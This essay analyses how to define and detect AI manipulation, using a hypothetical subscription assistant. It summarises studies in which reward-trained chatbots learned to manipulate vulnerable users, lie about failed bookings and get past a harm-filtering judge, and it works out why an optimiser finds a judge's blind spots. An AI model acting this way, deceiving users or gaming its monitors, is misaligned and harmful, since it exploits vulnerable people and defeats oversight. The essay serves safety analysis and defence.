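The researchers had told the chatbot to choose a tactic before writing each reply, and its choices served as the labels. The photo company couldn't easily do the same, because an assistant that learned its tactics from a reward may not choose one before it replies.

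Twelve of the 15 points disappeared when people could see what was happening, but this doesn't show that all 12 were manipulation. People who read that a chatbot may be manipulative might discount its good advice as well, and the study didn't test the same warnings on an honest chatbot.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy and was instructed to use facts and evidence and to hide its goal. With no disclosure, it moved people 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a label saying that it was an AI, it moved them 13.1 points, which isn't surprising because at least 98% of people in every group already knew this. A third group, who also read the chatbot's actual instructions before the conversation, moved only 6.3 points.

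The chatbot's method was the same in every group, yet people who had read the instructions rated the conversation as more manipulative and said they had argued against it more. They may have rejected sound arguments because they disliked the motive, or they may have checked claims that the others had accepted too easily, in which case the disclosure improved their reasoning. The size of the drop doesn't show which happened.

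### Choosing again after full disclosure

Each criterion suggests a more direct measurement. To measure hidden influence and lack of consent, the company could apply the disclosure test after a customer renews, by telling her how and why it chose its message and letting her choose again at no cost.

In the DISARM experiment, people who used neither of these safeguards learned the chatbot's hidden aim at the end and rated its advice lower as a result, but the researchers didn't ask them to rate the original belief again. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) did measure beliefs after a correction. In its experiments with 3,996 Americans, language models could substantially raise people's belief in conspiracy theories they had been unsure about, and later corrections reversed this. A correction gives people new facts,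 though, so the reversal doesn't show what they would have believed if they had learned only how the model had influenced them.

The company would need a comparison group to interpret its results. Some customers will cancel because any disclosure about chosen messages annoys them, and others will keep the plan because they don't like going back on a decision. The company could make the same disclosure to customers who renewed after a plain explanation of the two plans. If a fifth of those customers cancel, compared with half of those who received the line about shared memories, annoyance at the disclosure can't account for the whole difference.

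### Comparing with a balanced briefing

The endorsement criterion requires a different comparison, with customers who have received a balanced briefing and had time to think, which would approximate Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. The cards that Akbulut and colleagues used don't provide this comparison because they were as one-sided as the model. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion with a chat about a neutral topic, which told people nothing about the policy. Their results show how much AI changed people's views, but not whether it moved them away from what they would think if well informed.

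Comparing totals can also hide effects that cancel out. Suppose 40 of every 100 customers renew after a balanced briefing, and 40 of every 100 renew after the line about shared memories. If only 25 of the second 40 would also have renewed after the briefing, the line led 15 people to renew who would otherwise have left, and 15 to leave who would otherwise have renewed. So 30 in every 100 made a choice they wouldn't endorse. To find them, the company would have to brief the same customers after they chose and ask them to choose again.

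### Later regret

The company could instead wait a few months and ask customers whether they regret renewing. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after 5 to 10 months, but measured their attitudes rather than regret. By then, the AI models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

People forget good arguments too, so fading alone isn't a sign of manipulation. But views that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster. The AI models' effect faded less than the humans' did, with 14% of it remaining compared with 5%. This is mild evidence that people had thought about what the AI told them rather than simply being overwhelmed with claims. Regret would be more informative than fading, but it also depends on luck, such as whether a customer's phone breaks.

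### Answering the other side

A researcher could test whether an influence bypassed or impaired someone's reason by giving her the best case against her new view and asking for a reply. A customer who renewed because of the 500-photograph limit could say why a cheaper plan wouldn't suit her, while one who renewed out of guilt might have nothing to say about the plans.

The existing experiments measured something related, how much people resisted the chatbot during the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked people how much they had argued against it. In the DISARM experiment, people who went along with the chatbot more often also moved further towards its aim, with a correlation of 0.28. But someone can raise no objections because the argument is good, and be able to defend it afterwards.

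Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, describes an experiment in which Anthropic had 50 professional analysts evaluate an imaginary farming programme with help from its Claude Code agent. The analysts made four decisions about method, each between two reasonable options, and a coin toss determined which option the agent favoured. On average, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they already had a view, they changed it in 60% of cases if the agent disagreed and 6% if it agreed.

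Seventy-seven percent of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes word for word, but only 15% acknowledged this. About half considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's, although the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others. Such analysts could probably answer objections quite well, using reasons they had picked up from the agent without weighing the alternative.

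The coin toss suggests a way round this problem. The toss is unrelated to the merits of the options, so if the analysts' choices follow it, the cause must be the agent's advocacy. This doesn't yet show manipulation, because the agents weren't allowed to distort the data, and someone who hears good arguments for only one side may reasonably lean towards it. The researchers could then give each analyst an equally good case for the other option. If the analysts' final choices still depended on which side they had heard first, the arguments alone couldn't explain the difference. The photo company could test a new message similarly by giving every customer the full case for both plans and tossing a coin to choose who also sees the message.

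## Does an agency-based definition hold against a strong optimiser?

The photo company could test a few new messages with a coin toss, but its assistant may try thousands in one round of training. Another language model will therefore probably decide which ones to allow. Even if the definition covers every manipulative message, that model will misclassify some of them, and the assistant's search can find those.

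Suppose the judge misses 1% of manipulative messages, and each miss is independent. If the assistant tries n manipulative messages, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The table also shows the result for a judge that misses 0.1%.

| Manipulative messages tried | Judge misses 1% | Judge misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
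| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

Making the judge ten times more accurate means only that the assistant has to search about ten times longer.

A few misses might not matter if the company chose at random among the approved messages. Suppose the assistant writes 500 honest messages and 500 manipulative ones. The judge passes all the honest ones and, on average, 5 of the manipulative ones, so about 1% of the approved messages are manipulative. But training favours whichever approved message wins the most renewals. If every manipulative message would beat every honest one, the winner is manipulative whenever at least one gets through. If each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

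Real judges' mistakes are correlated. A judge that recognises one guilt trip will probably recognise a hundred rewordings of it, which makes the search harder than the table suggests. But a judge that overlooks one kind of message will probably overlook it every time, so once the assistant finds that kind of message, it can send it to every customer. Adding a second judge helps only if it catches messages the first one misses. If their misses were independent, two judges that each missed 1% of manipulative messages would both miss only 1 in 10,000, but two copies of the same language model would do little better than one.

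### Training against a judge

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to earn thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by other language models. In four kinds of conversation, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to try something harmful such as smoking, or asked about politics. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed without the users seeing it.

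The model had already received safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of these conversations. Within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through, because those replies earned better ratings.

The researchers then made most of the therapy users harder to exploit. Only 2% still rewarded harmful encouragement, and the notes the model received about them implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice. It did so even in a version where the notes didn't call them gullible. Because so few users are targeted, the behaviour is hard to catch by sampling. A reviewer who read 20 conversations at random would have a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

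Williams and colleagues also used a larger language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They gave it a general question about whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful, a set of principles, or a five-point scale. In a fourth version, they trained the chatbot to avoid conversations the judge had rejected. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best.

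In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. The model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Banning a listed tactic leads to the same kind of substitution, but here the judge used a general criterion instead of a list. The criterion was harm, so a judge looking for damage to the user's reasoning might have done better. It might also have approved the remark about the weather, which does bear on whether to travel.

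The therapy and political conversations went wrong in a different way. The judge was good at recognising harmful replies and removed many of them, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations the judge let through. A company that trains its assistant on whatever its judge approves may therefore teach the assistant to repeat the judge's mistakes.

Ordinary safety tests largely missed the harmful behaviour. The trained models often scored about the same as before on tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Mixing conventional safety examples into the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations.

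These results all come from simulated users, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. In the advice conversations, for instance, users who took up a harmful habit had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. The main model was small, with 8 billion parameters, but they found similar effects in models of up to 27 billion.

### What happened with other kinds of feedback

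Later experiments found milder versions of the problem. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. They had told the models to stay truthful. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other, the only improvement in ten comparisons. Misrepresentation in the second model's sales pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Human readers preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so what it learned from simulated customers also worked on people.

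A small share of biased feedback can make a model more deceptive. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), a model's deception rate rose from 26.9% to 30.5% after training on conversations in which a tenth of the users gave biased feedback, and to 33.5% when half of them did.

Some of the behaviour an optimiser finds is not manipulative. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to attract "love" reactions. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. After training, the model said "bye" in up to 2.8% of its messages, compared with 0.72% before, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The companion apps learned, or were designed, to keep people from leaving, whereas this model pushed conversations towards an end. A judge of manipulation would probably find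 nothing wrong with "Bye!", although users who wanted to keep talking got a worse service.

ChatGPT has had a similar problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the chatbot's model at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes weakened the main reward signal.

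OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon regret. But *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* warns that optimising over a longer period gives a system more opportunities to manipulate, since nobody becomes addicted to a recommender system in a single step. Williams and colleagues trained over conversations of up to 10 steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect that better training methods would make manipulation more effective.

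### Is there a line for the judge to find?

A company could at least correct its judge's mistakes if there were always a right answer about whether a message is manipulative. There may not be, because honest explanation and manipulation both simplify, omit and emphasise, as Stuart Armstrong argued in 2018. Even someone who tells the whole truth can steer a listener by choosing the order of the facts. The company could reward its assistant for improving the customer's understanding, but the assistant would then have a reason to aim for a particular state of mind in her, which also seems to describe manipulation.

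A commenter replied that Armstrong had shown only that naive attempts to specify manipulation fail, and that showing no specification exists would be much harder. This is a fair reply to the strongest version of the argument, but it doesn't give the company anything to program. Armstrong himself thought that banning extreme practices could help, especially if the AI had limited abilities, and that an AI would have less need to manipulate people if its values were closer to theirs.

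Armstrong developed the problem with an example in *The limits of corrigibility*, also from 2018. An ageing billionaire is dividing his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family albums. He can't look through them all, so the photographs on top will affect his will. The valet could choose a representative selection, but he has to decide what it should represent. The billionaire says he cares only whether his grandnephews were kind, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. It isn't obvious whether an honest valet should coax him or choose photographs as if he had already admitted it.

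Armstrong concluded that if an AI could convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation, no list of bad methods could be complete. The AI's designers would have to judge it by comparing where people ended up with what they truly valued. That comparison brings back the dispute over which version of a person sets the standard.

Paul Christiano suggested in reply that people could ask the AI what it was trying to achieve. If it said, "To get you to believe X," he would tell it to stop. If it lied, he would expect further questions to expose an inconsistency, unless the AI had built an elaborate web of lies. He thought there were no borderline cases between an AI that did this and one that was behaving well.

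Armstrong answered that the valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will. Another commenter imagined an AI that openly offers to present the arguments for and against a moral view but gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument. It could answer every question honestly and still convince someone of a mistaken view. Christiano accepted this risk because people also make moral mistakes when they think for themselves. He wanted an AI that tried to help people in the way they wanted, and didn't expect it to rule out moral error.

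The experiment with simulated users gives another reason not to rely on asking the model. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. But if the photo assistant learned to justify itself the same way, it might tell the company that every guilt trip was for the customer's own good.

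### People without settled goals

Steven Byrnes made a more fundamental objection in 2026. He argues that people's goals are partly unsettled and that almost anything they hear, including plain facts, can change those goals. A customer may have no fixed view about how much her old photographs matter. If so, she has no definite goal for the assistant to respect or subvert, and there is no principled line between advising her and manipulating her.

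Byrnes thinks the line between manipulation and acceptable influence seems sharp because of how people picture free will. If Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, people trace the action back to Bob's will and not to hers. But her decisions always have earlier causes, such as her biology and circumstances. An AI that could predict those causes well would have little use for the idea that some decisions start with her and others don't. Byrnes adds that people tend to say "counsel" for influence they approve of and "manipulation" for influence they dislike. An AI with a strong goal of its own might therefore gradually shift people's norms towards that goal while regarding each step as helpful advice.

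One commenter agreed that there is no sharp line but thought people could make the necessary judgement calls. They wouldn't get the best possible future by every criterion, but they could get one they liked both in advance and afterwards. Another commenter denied that the idea of manipulation depends on free will, at least where it involves deception. On this commenter's account, an AI deceives someone if it says false or partial things that predictably give them wrong beliefs, and they then act on those beliefs in a way that serves the AI's preferences.

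Human judgement may well be enough for a photo company. A reviewer can reject the line about shared memories without a theory of free will. But human judgement is less reliable when the AI can influence the people making it. Byrnes makes this point about any AI that learns right and wrong from human judgement and culture, since both can change. If assistants guilt-tripped millions of people for several years, new reviewers might consider guilt trips ordinary service.

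The company could slow this down by keeping a set of old messages and verdicts and checking new reviewers against them. That would also preserve the old reviewers' mistakes, so the company would need a way to tell whether a changed verdict was an improvement. Byrnes is concerned with a future, brain-like AI that pursues long-term goals, and he declines to say whether his argument applies to language models.

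### Listing what the assistant may do

The company could specify which influence it permits and block the rest, instead of looking for forbidden influence. A commenter on Armstrong's argument compared this to computer security, where rejecting by default is usually safer than accepting by default. He was more hopeful about defining explanation than improper manipulation.

The photo company could restrict its assistant to facts from the customer's account and the price list, in fixed wording. That would stop the line about shared memories and guilt trips nobody has thought of yet. The judge would only have to compare each message with the approved sentences, which ordinary software can do without errors.

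The assistant could still choose which facts to send and in what order. With ten approved facts and room for three, it can write 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 different messages. Training would find the one that keeps the most customers, perhaps three drawbacks of the free plan in the most discouraging order. The company could prevent this by always showing the same three facts in the same order, for example the two prices, then the storage limits, then the number of photographs the customer has, so that the assistant has nothing to optimise.

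It would also be much less useful. A customer who asked whether her brother would lose his pictures would get no answer unless someone had foreseen the question. This may be acceptable on a cancellation page, where most conversations are short and similar. It would hardly work for a companion like Denise's, because people want to talk to a companion about anything. Approving whole subjects, such as "animals", would leave the companion free to choose what to say about them.

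### Removing the stake in the answer

The assistant searches for the judge's mistakes because manipulative messages that get past the judge earn more renewals. If the assistant weren't rewarded for renewals, those messages would have no advantage over honest ones, and a judge that missed 1% of manipulative messages would continue to miss roughly 1%. Changing the incentive could therefore prevent more manipulation than improving the judge.

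*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* says a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. Designers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. In the photo company's diagram, one arrow runs from the assistant's message to the customer's state of mind and another runs from there to the reward, so the assistant has an incentive to influence her state of mind. Designers can try to remove that incentive by limiting what the system can do, penalising influence, or training the system as if its outputs had no effect on certain parts of a person's state.

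Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed a method of this last kind in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Ordinary training maximises U(a, Zₐ), where a is the system's action, U is the reward and Zₐ is the delicate state that results from the action. Their method instead maximises U(a, Z₀), where Z₀ is the delicate state that would have resulted from some default action. The system then gains nothing in training by changing the delicate state.

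One example of this is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point. The short path is worth 10, but someone is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. An agent trained with the new objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

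For the photo company, the result depends on what counts as delicate. The earlier invented example gave the number of points each message adds to the renewal rate. Suppose that the default is to send no message, that the guilt message works only through the customer's feelings, and that the other messages work only through her beliefs.

| Message | Ordinary score | Score if her feelings are delicate | Score if her feelings and beliefs are delicate |
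|---|---|---|---|
| False deadline | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Guilt | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| One-sided but true comparison | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Plain explanation | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If the designers treat only her feelings as delicate, the assistant no longer gains by making her feel guilty, but the false deadline still scores highest. If they treat her beliefs as delicate too, the assistant has no reason to manipulate her or to explain anything. Rational persuasion works by changing beliefs, so this method can't separate it from manipulation unless the designers can say which changes in belief are acceptable. They would also have to separate feelings from beliefs, which would be difficult for the message about the brother's pictures.

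The company would also need to know how the customer would have reacted to the default. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone can't generally establish this when the effects occur over more than one step, so designers have to rely on assumptions or a simulation.

Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated system that recommended articles to users, who became more interested in whatever it showed them. The recommendations were about as accurate as under ordinary training, and users' preferences drifted more slowly, but even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. An assistant with no incentive to secure renewals might still make a lonely customer feel guilty if it had learned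 to talk that way from its training text.

### Judging the influencer instead of the message

Michael Klenk's definition of manipulation also turns attention from the message to the reasons for choosing it. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is careless influence. One party acts manipulatively towards another if two conditions hold:

- It aims to get the other to do, think or feel something by some method.
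- It disregards whether that method reveals to the other any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk illustrates this with reminders from the meditation app Headspace. The reminders are manipulative if the designers would have chosen them to increase use of the app even if the reminders revealed no reason to meditate. They are no less manipulative when users are aware of the influence.

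An optimiser can't easily get around this definition by rewording its messages. The company can examine how training selects messages instead of checking thousands of them. The photo assistant's training selects whatever messages win renewals, whether or not they reveal a reason to renew. If an AI's training can be treated as a substitute for its aims, everything the assistant writes to win a renewal is manipulative.

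Like Gorin's definition, Klenk's covers the plain explanation of the two plans. Klenk expects it to cover a lot of ordinary selling too, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. His definition would work better as a test for a training method than as a filter for messages.

Passing that test would require a reward that depends on revealing reasons. The company could ask each customer a few questions about both plans at the end of the conversation and reward the assistant for correct answers, whether or not the customer renews. A false deadline would then lower the assistant's score, and so would a one-sided comparison if the questions covered what it left out. But the assistant would have a reason to look for weaknesses in the questions, and it might drill the customer on the answers or leave out anything the questions didn't cover. The company could vary the questions, but the assistant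 would still be optimising against its measure of understanding, just as it was against its judge of manipulation.

### Why a teacher can't be indifferent

Rewarding understanding gives the assistant a stake in what the customer believes, though not in what she chooses. Byrnes argues that a useful AI needs some such stake. He wants future AI to discover unfamiliar truths and explain them, which he thinks it can't do well unless it cares whether the listener understands. He would like it to behave like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices when people are confused and works out how to set them straight. He therefore rejects the idea of an AI that offers relevant information and doesn't care what people end up wanting, though he thinks the idea has a lot going for it.

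*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that a tutoring system that chooses the order of maths exercises is useful only because it aims to change what students believe. If a definition treated every intentional influence as manipulation, a ban on manipulation would prohibit this system. The paper adds that people can meaningfully consent to such influence, for example by asking a recommender system to help them learn more maths.

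A commenter objected that Byrnes's disagreeable nerd would be hard to tell apart from someone who sincerely wants people to understand a conspiracy theory. Both care what the listener concludes, notice her doubts and look for better ways to explain. People who don't already know who is right may not be able to tell from how the two teach.

This matters less for the photo company, because anyone can look up how many photographs the free plan holds. The assistant can aim for the customer to get that number right without aiming for her to choose a particular plan. These aims are harder to separate with a subject like zoos. An assistant that aimed to help Denise understand how captivity affects elephants would probably also change what she wanted to do about it, and there is no agreed set of correct answers to test her on. The company could require her to be able to state the best case for each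 side, but someone would have to decide which arguments to include.

### Adding context and disclosing the source

The company could also accept that some manipulative messages will get through and try to protect the people who read them. Tarsney proposes "defensive systems", AI systems that assess what other AI systems write and add the context a reader is missing. Such a system could add a note under the one-sided comparison, such as "You have never used any of these features." This would bring the customer closer to his semi-ideal conditions without anyone banning the message.

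He would support these systems with three disclosure rules, which could apply by law or by custom:

- "Which bot?" rules would identify the exact version of the model that wrote a message, so that people could learn which ones mislead.
- "What prompt?" rules would reveal the instructions it received.
- "Original output" rules would preserve its full, unedited answer, so that a political campaign, for example, couldn't quote a trustworthy model selectively.

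The rule about prompts wouldn't reveal much about the photo assistant. The assistant learned its guilt trips from the reward, so its prompt might contain only "Help customers with their subscriptions." Identifying the model would be more useful, especially if the company also had to disclose what it trained the model to achieve.

Tarsney thinks a defender may be able to hold off a more capable manipulator, because it is generally easier to lead people towards the beliefs they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions than away from them. A manipulator, unlike a truthful defender, has to work against what people would conclude from the available information, and usually has to keep its falsehoods consistent. He points out that most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets, and that people make far more money by selling things that buyers really value than by running scams.

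These advantages are smaller against an assistant that selects true facts, because it has no lies to keep consistent. They could also shrink if the company trained the assistant on renewals that customers made after reading the defender's notes. The assistant would then learn which messages still persuaded customers who had read the notes, much as the booking model learned what its judge would allow. To avoid this, the company would have to keep the defender's notes out of training or stop rewarding renewals.

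Tarsney acknowledges that an AI with harmful goals might need to deceive people only once or twice to gain a decisive advantage, so defenders should also test AI systems before release. He doesn't think a defender has any natural advantage at detecting a general tendency to mislead, but people could give it artificial ones. They could let the defender fully inspect the AI being tested while telling that AI as little as possible about the defender. They could also run thousands of simulated conversations and erase the tested AI's memory after each. In one, the AI might meet someone who seems naive, corruptible and powerful, such as a senior military officer, and the defender would record whether the AI took advantage of that person.

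The photo company's tests would need to include simulated customers who are lonely or recently widowed, because an assistant like the therapy chatbot would treat everyone else well.
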